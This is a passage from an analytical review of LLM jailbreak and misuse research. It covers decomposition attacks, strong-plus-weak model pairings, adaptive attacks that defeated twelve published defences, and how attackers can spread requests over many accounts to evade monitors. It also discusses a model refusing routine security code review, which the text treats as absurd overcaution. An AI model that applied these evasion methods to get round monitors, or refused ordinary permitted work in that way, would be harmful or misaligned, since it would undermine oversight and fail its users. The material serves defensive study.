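A model's written reasoning may not include everything it has inferred, so some researchers examine its internal activity, usually by training probes like the one in Anthropic's latest classifier system.

Lee and colleagues found strong internal signals of harm that arises only from an image and a prompt together. The best signals had an AUC of up to 0.99. This is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful pair scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect. These signals did not control whether the model refused, which shows that a model can detect the harm in a combination without that signal causing its refusal. The models had already been trained against this kind of harm, so ordinary models may not have equally clear signals.

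The same gap exists when a request isn't built from harmless parts. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that vary how much computation they spend on each token. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 led to a harmful answer even though the model's internal state partway through the computation marked the prompt as dangerous. In some cases, changing a single later decision about which computation to run reversed the outcome.

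This is moderately good news for defenders. If a model's activity contains a signal of harm that the model fails to act on, a developer can connect a filter to it, as Anthropic has done. But the result depends on what the probe is trained to detect. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, using 10,800 attempts with 35 attack methods on five open models. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on attack types they had been trained on, and over 80% for three of the models. On attack types left out of the training, their average accuracy was usually below 70%, and they often did worse than guessing.

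Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a model. A probe for known attack methods would therefore tend to miss new ones, as any list of known attacks does. A probe for harmful content is more likely to detect a request assembled in a new way, because the content stays the same however the user assembles it.

### Jailbroken answers can be worse

Success rates usually count how often a model gives a harmful answer, but a confident answer can be wrong. Checking directly whether an answer is correct is difficult because few people are qualified to judge instructions for making a weapon.

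Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

where "before" refers to the original model without the added refusals, and "after" covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the tax is 75%.

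The tax, or loss of accuracy, varied widely between attacks that were about equally good at getting an answer. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance barely reduced accuracy, while attacks in which another language model rewrote the question reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%.

Nikolić and colleagues also controlled for unfamiliar wording. They rewrote mathematics problems to involve bombs and other dangerous things, so that a model's existing safety training would make it refuse. A model might get such problems wrong just because they are strange, so the researchers made a matching set about unicorns and magic potions and kept only the problems the model could solve in that version.

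The tax can change which of two attacks is more worrying. Suppose one attack gets an answer 90% of the time but leaves accuracy at 20%, while another gets an answer half the time and leaves accuracy at 76%. The first produces a correct answer in 18% of attempts and the second in 38%. Huang and colleagues' results are more solid than most by this standard, because they had people confirm that each successful answer was specific and factually correct. Fu and colleagues relied on a language model to judge whether an answer fulfilled the request, which is weaker evidence that the answer was useful.

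Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on harmless biology and science questions using 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used codes. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it reasoned for as long as possible. Much of the difference arose because the stronger models could read codes that Haiku could not.

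A more capable model may refuse more reliably, but each successful jailbreak of it gives the attacker a better answer. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe.

Jailbreaks still reduce models' performance on hard tasks. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test of longer tasks with tools, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards fell by 40% under some of the jailbreaks. A composed request that leaves the model with a long project may therefore still produce poor work.

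Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current filters, so the small loss of accuracy they cause matters less in practice. The exception is an attack in which a computer searches for a string of text to put in front of the question. On a set of 25 harmful prompts, it got past the filter at least 92% of the time for each of the three protected models, and it reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. This attack leaves the question intact, so the model has nothing to decode or assemble.

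## Can harmless answers add up to a forbidden result?

In decomposition, the user splits a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless, makes them separately and combines the answers. If the pieces arrived in one prompt, the model would have enough information to identify the task. Because it never receives the whole task, it could judge every request correctly and still contribute to harm.

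Decomposition differs in kind from a jailbreak because no single output breaks a rule. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with the splitting attack that Kang and colleagues tested in 2023. In that attack, the model put the pieces together and wrote a forbidden answer, which a good output filter could have blocked, but decomposition may produce no such answer.

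*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities. They used language models to write cover letters and answer interview questions, as honest applicants also do. The fraud lay in the false identity, which a request for a cover letter doesn't have to mention.

### Mosaic prompts

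Glukhov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* that mosaic prompts work because the meaning of a complicated text depends on both its parts and the structure that joins them. A user who knows the structure can ask for the parts in separate conversations. A filter can check that each part is permitted, but it has no access to the other parts or the structure. The paper notes that Isaac Asimov described this loophole in his fictional Three Laws of Robotics, under which several robots could together poison someone by each performing an innocent-looking step.

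Unlike the theorem about re-codings, this argument also covers rules about the form of a text, such as a list of banned words. Any forbidden text can be broken into permitted parts, even if those parts are single letters, because a model that couldn't print letters would be useless.

The letters example also shows the argument's main weakness, which Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who can request the right letters in the right order already knows the text, so they learn nothing from the model's answers. For decomposition to be dangerous, the parts must be large enough to teach the user something and small enough to seem harmless. The argument doesn't show that a given forbidden task has such parts, so researchers have to find out by trying.

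### Combining a strong model with a weak one

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested pairs of models, each combining a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak model that often complies but lacks skill. Many harmful tasks have a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part, so an adversary can give the first to the strong model and the second to the weak one.

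In the largest test, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model wrote the program from a prompt that didn't mention the flaw, and the weak model then added it. The test had 300 such tasks, and GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. The table compares the weak models' success rates alone and with Claude 3 Opus, which never succeeded by itself.

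| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |

The figure for each model alone is the better of two attempts, one with the whole task at once and one where the same model did both steps. This control shows that the improvement comes from adding the strong model, not from splitting the task. But the improvement varies a lot, with Llama 2 70B gaining 39 percentage points and Mixtral only six.

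Some tasks have no obvious subtasks. For these, the weak model proposed three related but harmless tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples for the original task. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, this raised the best success rate from 10.8% to 21.5%. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned strong model can enable harm without producing a malicious output.

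Brown and colleagues tested newer models on 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. They chose questions that safety-trained models refused and small open models got wrong. A small open model split each question into parts, asked a strong safety-trained model about them, and used the replies to choose an answer. Guessing among the four options would be right about 25% of the time.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Decomposition |
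|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

Against most of these models, decomposition did about as well as the best jailbreak. The exception was GPT-5, which resisted the jailbreaks much better than the older models did but was still vulnerable to decomposition. However, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts, so many of them evidently still looked suspicious. Choosing the right option is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project. Brown and colleagues also found smaller gains on questions about cybersecurity.

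### What the user has to know already

These results weaken the objection that a user must know the structure of a task before splitting it. The small model could split questions it couldn't answer. Brown and colleagues raised its score with o3 from 52.0% to 68.8% by training it on 700 examples of splitting harmless questions and letting it split questions into more parts. General skill at breaking down problems can therefore replace some expertise. It probably replaces less in a real project, where there are no answer options and a novice may not notice that a part is missing.

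Another objection, often correct, is that many of the parts are available without AI. Brown and colleagues mention a man who used ChatGPT before an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He asked, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which he could have looked up elsewhere. They also found that web searches and unguarded open models could solve most of the tasks in existing safety tests. A guarded model that helps with such tasks may save the user time, but it doesn't give them an ability they lacked.

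Brown and colleagues therefore measure misuse uplift, the weak model's success rate with the strong model's help minus its success rate alone. If the small model scores about 25% by guessing, its uplift from GPT-5 is about 26 percentage points. Only about 1% of the questions they generated were hard enough, were refused by the strong models, and could be answered by models without safeguards. Cases in which a guarded model makes a real difference do exist, but they may be fairly uncommon.

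### Measuring what leaks

Harmless answers can add up to a forbidden result. Suppose a company's assistant must not reveal which of eight employees has won an award. The caterer asks whether the winner is vegetarian, the travel desk asks whether the winner needs a flight, and the receptionist asks whether the winner needs a parking space. Each has a good reason to ask, but if each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, anyone who collects all three answers knows who won.

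In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues measure how much a user learns about a forbidden answer. If the user gives the correct answer a probability of *p* before the conversation and *p*′ afterwards, the leakage is

p′ log(p′/p)

The factor *p*′ at the front makes a rise from 10% to 90% count for much more than a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%. In the puzzle, the probability of the right name starts at 1/8 and rises to 1/4, 1/2 and then 1. With logarithms to base 2, the total leakage is 0.25 bits after one answer, 1 bit after two and 3 bits after three. The last answer leaks the most because the earlier ones made it so informative.

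By their definition, a safe system keeps the average leakage below a limit even in the worst case, which includes users who already know a lot. If a system leaks at most *ε* per answer, then *k* answers in separate conversations leak at most *kε*, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. They show that this term is zero if the model's answers are deterministic. In the puzzle, the worst case is a user who has narrowed the list to two names, for whom one more answer leaks 1 bit. Three answers can therefore leak at most 3 bits, and in the puzzle they leak exactly 3.

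To enforce the limit, Glukhov and colleagues propose a mechanism that sometimes returns a blank instead of the model's answer. It returns the real answer with probability

t = ε / (worst-case leakage of one answer)

or always, if the worst case is already below the limit. Suppose the company wants three questions to leak no more than 0.3 bits in total. Then *ε* is 0.1 and so is *t*, and the caterer gets an answer one time in ten. If the company has to allow for thirty questions, the caterer gets an answer one time in a hundred. Honest users lose usefulness in the same proportion. Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for any mechanism that meets their definition: an honest user can learn a lot only if what they want to know is sufficiently different from what the system must hide.

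The guarantee covers only the average, so even when *t* is 0.1, all three answers get through one time in a thousand and reveal the winner. The company also has to know the worst-case leakage of every possible question for every possible user. It can calculate this for a list of eight employees, but nobody knows how to do so for all of chemistry.

The formula is more useful for comparing attacks. Glukhov and colleagues tested decomposition and a standard jailbreak on questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, using two attacking models. Decomposition leaked more on average in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. With one of the attackers, average leakage on the biology questions was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for the jailbreak. Decomposition also triggered the filters less often, at 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak.

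### Watching one user's requests

If single requests don't reveal enough, a company has good reason to examine several together, because filters that judge one request at a time do badly when a harmful task is split up. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) split 253 harmful tasks for AI agents into an average of six parts each. Three guard models, a type of filter, labelled about 97% of the parts harmless.

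Brown and colleagues compared judging single prompts with judging users by many of their prompts. On single prompts, the guard model Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 for decomposition attacks, not much better than guessing, and 0.71 for jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. They then gave each model up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts and asked it to judge the user. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for a larger Llama model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained guard model.

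A monitor works better when it keeps a user's most suspicious prompts rather than the most recent ones, because a user can push a revealing request out of a short history by asking many harmless questions. But harmless questions still significantly increased false alarms for every monitor that Brown and colleagues tried. *Magnet* (2026) reports a similar weakness in monitors that compress a user's history too simply, since irrelevant material can crowd out the signal. It recommends tracking what a user has produced over time instead of guessing the user's intent.

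The same problem arises when agents use tools. *AgentHazard* (2026) tests agents on sequences of steps that each look legitimate but together cause harm.

Monitors do much better when all the parts are in one conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on 582 harmful agent tasks that a user had split into three to thirteen requests, along with 583 harmless ones. Most monitors caught 78% to 96% of the harmful tasks while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones.

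A false-alarm rate of 10% is far too high for a public service. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, a monitor that caught 96% of attacks would flag about a thousand harmless conversations for each attack it caught.

Pramod and colleagues also checked when the monitors flagged harmful tasks. They counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent had first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that achieved the user's goal. Even the monitors that judged the agent's own actions gave well-timed flags in only 33% to 50% of the harmful tasks. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag is better than a late one if the user is an attacker, but it rests on weaker evidence.

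Some monitors seem to react to how a request sounds more than to what the agent does. In one test, the agent refused when it reached the harmful step, but most versions of the action-based monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. A single language model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, so the exact rates may not carry over to real agents.

### Requests spread over many accounts

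A user can also divide the parts among several accounts. In a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, attackers used its Claude Code tool against about thirty targets. Their own software divided the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic discovered the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions and banned the accounts. Brown and colleagues cite this as evidence that monitoring accounts can work, although Anthropic did not say how the attackers had divided the work among the accounts.

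Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a similar attack to test defences. The open model gpt-oss-120b planned the work and passed the parts to copies of GPT-5.2 that never received the whole task. On a set of difficult security exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and 37% to 40% with GPT-5.2's help. At modest false-alarm rates, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught almost every attack that stayed within a single conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over several accounts.

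Their own monitor groups similar conversations from different accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model examines the conversations in it together. This caught the distributed attacks about 30% earlier and caused almost no delay for 99% of traffic. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse a successful prompt on several accounts. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The tests used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a real service presumably has far more.

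Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that such monitoring has a limit. Suppose three accounts each request one part of a task. They may belong to three strangers or to one person who will combine the answers. If the company's records are the same in both cases, any monitor that relies on them must respond the same way. Understanding the requests better doesn't help, because the monitor lacks information about who will receive the answers.

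They also calculate the cost of blocking requests anyway. Suppose honest users request the same parts as the attacker, and nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from theirs. If the attacker gets one attempt at each part, the best possible monitor leaves an attack success rate of

1 − B/D

Here *D* is the number of honest requests for the necessary part that the fewest people want, and *B* is the average number of those requests that the monitor blocks. If nine honest users request that part, the monitor has to block all nine to be sure of stopping the attack. If it blocks three on average, the attack still succeeds two times in three.

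The company can be stricter with new accounts if honest users keep returning under accounts it recognises. In one calculation by Sun and colleagues, this stopped every attack while blocking 0.8% of the honest requests for the same parts. When honest requests also came from new accounts, that share rose to 17.5%. But the favourable result assumes that attackers try only once. Attacks succeeded 37% of the time after two attempts and 92% after sixteen.

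Sun and colleagues then tested eight practical monitors on 91 programming tasks with a harmful purpose. Each monitor was allowed to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Within these limits, the best monitor still let 97.6% of attacks succeed. A monitor with perfect information about what each request provided stopped every attack, but only by blocking 22% of the honest requests for the same parts. A hypothetical monitor that also had information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack and blocked no honest requests.

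One of the eight was a version of Brown and colleagues' conversation-grouping monitor, and it stopped nothing within the limits. The two results are compatible because Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary programming and web conversations, while Sun and colleagues added thousands of honest requests for exactly the parts the attacker needed. Nobody outside the AI companies knows which is closer to real traffic, and even the companies can't observe who combines answers elsewhere. If few honest users want a part, blocking it affects few of them. With only one honest request for each of the attacker's, one of the monitors cut the success rate to 39.8%, but the rate rose to 84.2% when the attacker had five attempts.

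Making new accounts harder to obtain would help more than a more sophisticated monitor. Brown and colleagues suggest stronger identity and payment checks, perhaps modelled on banks' know-your-customer rules. They add that frequent switching between accounts may itself look unusual. Sun and colleagues agree that their proof would not apply if accounts could be reliably linked, but such checks also make the service less private and harder for honest people to use.

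Even a company that knew all its customers could monitor only its own service. A user can take parts of a task to a competitor, whose records the company can't read, or to an open-weight model on their own computer, which nobody monitors. The weak models in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were open-weight models. In the test with flawed programs, the company behind the strong model would have received only a request for a well-written program.

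## Does raising the attacker's cost count as success?

The worst-case proofs against filters show that some attack will succeed, even if it is very rare or takes enormous resources. Companies that run language models mostly make a different claim, that attacks on their systems take a lot of time and resources and are limited in what they achieve. Both can be true, so the dispute is about whether making attacks hard enough is an acceptable substitute for a guarantee.

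### Guarantees and costs

A guarantee limits every possible attack, while an estimate of the attacker's effort covers only the attacks that people have tried so far. For example, on the server that Dullien intended to build, an attacker who sends *n* messages has at most an *n*/2³² chance of getting the secret, so any attacker needs at least 2.1 billion messages for a 50% chance.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts per success on average. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of requests and GPT-6 Astra 8.5%. At those rates, an attacker would need about 2.4 attempts per success against Sol and 11.8 against Astra. If each attempt takes five minutes, the average time per success rises from about 12 minutes to 59.

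The assumption of independence matters a lot here. Perhaps 8.5% of the test prompts work against Astra every time and the rest never do. In that case, an attacker who has one of the working prompts needs only one attempt, and the average success rate doesn't predict what they can do.

Most encryption also relies on attackers having limited computing power. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) accept this kind of security but distinguish it from a defence that can be broken with a few days of computing on ordinary graphics processors. Breaking good encryption would take more computation than current technology can deliver, while many people can afford to rent graphics processors for a few days.

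### Defences against adaptive attackers

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

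They blame the gap on weak testing. Developers often replay a fixed collection of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack program with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence. In most of the new tests, a language model proposed a prompt, received a score for how well it had worked, and used the score to propose a better one.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attack |
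|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in a prompt | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts the model's processing of harmful output | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
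| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter for malicious text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters for malicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

On a standard set of fixed attacks, the success rate against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had been as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. The result for circuit breakers is the strongest evidence against the view that better training can close the gaps. The method had done well in Zou and colleagues' original tests, and Schwinn's attack on it needed direct access to the model's internal numbers, but the new attack used only text.

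These results show that the defences are much weaker than their developers thought, but not how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was. When attacking filters, they could also see the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a company need not reveal. Their attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

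More than 500 people in an online competition collectively broke every test in a selected set, while an automated search broke 69%. A test counted as broken if any participant broke it, so a single attacker would presumably do worse.

The 12 defences don't include CaMeL or Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and a company can combine several defences. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking filters didn't solve the problem, though they still recommend filters to stop unsophisticated attackers. They also point out that failing to break a defence in a test never proves it robust.

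### The effort needed to jailbreak recent models

The best public figures on attacker effort come from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested advanced models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reviews two years of this work. The time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, about a 40-fold increase (UKTN, 2025). They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

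Several hours is still only a working day for an expert. But the testers may have had advantages that criminals lack. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, versions of the model without some protections, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, suggest that jailbreaking the model takes much more effort. According to SC Media, a public bounty programme produced about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, or about one per 500 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

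The absence of a universal jailbreak also gives a rough lower limit on the average time needed to find one. If people like these found one every 333 hours on average, there would be only about a 5% chance of 1,000 hours passing without one, so the true average is probably longer. This limit can't be compared directly with the AI Security Institute's several hours, because a bounty attracts people of very mixed skill who don't get the Institute's access.

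Anthropic also ran automated attacks in which the attacker had up to 400 turns of conversation and could go back and try something else whenever the model blocked it. These succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had no successful jailbreaks of its full system on more realistic ones.

An outside test found the same difference between old and new attacks that Nasr and colleagues describe. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request rarely worked anymore, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that kept adjusting to the model's responses.

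Later models continue the trend. In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1. It also reported that the model's filters flagged fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch, despite a wider safety margin. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and new automated attacks. Both companies were assessing products they sell, but their reports point in the same direction as the AI Security Institute's findings.

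In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic continues to offer Fable to the public and Mythos to vetted users, and invites organisations with legitimate work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Vetting these users lets the company be stricter with everyone else.

### How much resistance is enough

In June 2026 the US government had to decide whether a model that was hard but not impossible to jailbreak could stay on the market. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a few partners who used it to defend software. Somebody soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

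On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including its foreign employees. It couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter did not explain the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

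The concern was the report from Amazon's researchers. Willison (2026) relays an account of their work by the security expert Katie Moussouris. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review code with known or deliberately planted flaws for security problems, and it refused. They then asked it to repair the code, and it did. In several further steps, partly by hand, they turned the repairs into scripts that tested them.

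Repairing code is one of the main things people pay a programming model to do, but a repair also reveals where the flaw was, so this is a real case of composition. Willison and Moussouris think it absurd to treat such repairs as a dangerous bypass. They have a good case, since the alternative is a programming model that leaves security flaws unfixed.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a different account. He wrote on 13 June that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, and denied any link with the company's earlier disputes with the administration. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic had heard of the technique and considered it harmless.

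Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, no leading company could release one. On the evidence from the AI Security Institute, that is correct. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) concludes that there is no foolproof way to stop people from using AI models for harmful tasks, whichever company makes the models. But that doesn't settle how much resistance a government should require. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

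The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added its new filter and promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the testers and the officials who imposed the controls disagreed about whether the old safeguards were strong enough.

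A standard is hard to extract from this. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which no one can measure. The problem extended to OpenAI, which the government asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

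Anthropic has since drafted a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
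- how easily an attacker can learn the technique

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, whatever its other scores. The Amazon technique would presumably get a 0 or close to it, because even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

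This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks matter, and it would have given officials something more definite to argue about. It also takes some account of composition, because assessors can raise a score if several jailbreaks are worse in combination. However, the companies that wrote the scale benefit if it is lenient, and the comparison with existing tools would be much less reassuring for a model far ahead of all others.

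### Paying once and reusing the method

Dullien warned that an attacker may have to work out a new way of programming a weird machine only once. If the same is true of jailbreaks, the hours testers spend finding one are a poor measure of the effort an attacker needs for each harmful answer.

Suppose a jailbreak takes *F* minutes to find and *c* minutes to use, and works *N* times before the company blocks it. The average cost per success is

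*F*/*N* + *c*

In the table, *c* is one minute, and the two jailbreaks compared take ten minutes and 400 minutes to find. These times are illustrative, but the 40-fold difference between them is the one the AI Security Institute measured.

| Uses before the company blocks it | Cost per success if it takes 10 minutes to find | Cost per success if it takes 400 minutes to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 minutes | 401 minutes |
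| 10 | 2 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 100 | 1.1 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1.01 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

Making the method 40 times harder to find makes each success about 36 times as expensive if the method works only once, but only 39% more expensive if it works a thousand times. Dullien's warning is therefore correct for any jailbreak that keeps working, and Brown and colleagues found that attackers do reuse such prompts.

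The person who puts in the effort *F* to find a technique need not be the person who benefits from it. Under Anthropic's scale, a technique that takes months of specialist work gets the lowest score for how easily attackers can learn it while it stays confidential, and the highest once somebody publishes it. The score rises even though the model hasn't changed, because everyone else can now skip the search.

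A company can limit the damage by making each jailbreak narrow, so that an attacker has to find another for the next task, or by blocking each one quickly. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive and to catch the rest through monitoring. Narrowness helps most against projects with many steps, because the attacker may have to incur *F* again at every step.

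### Patches, bans and bounties

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change the safeguards for every user at once. Anthropic took less than three weeks to train and deploy a filter against the Amazon technique. OpenAI repeatedly tests its models against old jailbreaks, which should show whether a new model has become vulnerable again to a method the company had already blocked.

A patch makes the attacker start over only if it blocks the whole method. The attacks that Kang and colleagues reported to OpenAI in 2023 soon worked again with modifications, so the second *F* was much smaller than the first. Anthropic concedes that flaws in ordinary software are generally easier to find and fix than jailbreaks. Patches also burden honest users. A company that kept adding filters like the one against the Amazon technique could eventually make its model useless for programming.

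The company also has to find out about the jailbreak. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customers' data, partly to investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that this made the model less attractive to them. An attacker who tells nobody about a jailbreak and uses it sparingly could still escape notice for a long time.

Account bans make it harder to search for a jailbreak. The participants in the Fable 5 bounty made about 50,000 attempts for each jailbreak they found. If a company banned every account after 100 suspicious attempts, a criminal who needed as many attempts would need 500 accounts. OpenAI uses a milder measure: Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that the company considers high-risk. Both measures depend on accounts being hard to replace, and neither does much to stop someone who already has a working jailbreak.

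Bounties address that problem by paying people to report methods before criminals use them. Anthropic now runs a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. A successful report lets the company block a jailbreak before anyone uses it for harm, which is the best outcome in the table for the defender. Bounties also produce the most useful public figures on cost, though people who would rather sell or use a jailbreak have no reason to take part.

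Together these measures make raising the attacker's cost a reasonable standard of success for hosted models, at least where a single harmful answer does limited damage. A fraudster who needs thousands of answers will probably give up or go elsewhere if the method keeps breaking. The standard is much weaker for something like a biological weapon, where an attacker with enough money might need to succeed only once. An attack that takes 500 hours of skilled work is beyond most individuals, but a government or a large criminal group could easily fund it.

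### Models that anyone can download

None of this works for an open-weight model. Once people have copies on their own computers, the developer can't add a filter to those copies, ban their users or read their logs. A jailbreak of one version keeps working as long as anyone has that version, so *N* has no limit and the cost per success falls towards the cost of a single use.

The search also takes less effort, because an attacker can make unlimited attempts in private and examine the model's internal calculations, which Nasr and colleagues treat as the most powerful form of access. The attacker may not need a jailbreak at all, because a little further training can remove the refusals. One person can then publish the retrained model for everyone else to download.

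The developer of an open model can still use a bounty to learn what to fix in the next version, but people can keep using the old one. Filtering the training data is therefore the developer's main lasting protection.

Open models also limit what protecting hosted models can achieve. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was among the models that could find the same flaws as Fable 5 in the Amazon test. When a model that anyone can download can do a task, an attacker has little reason to spend 500 hours getting a hosted model to do it.
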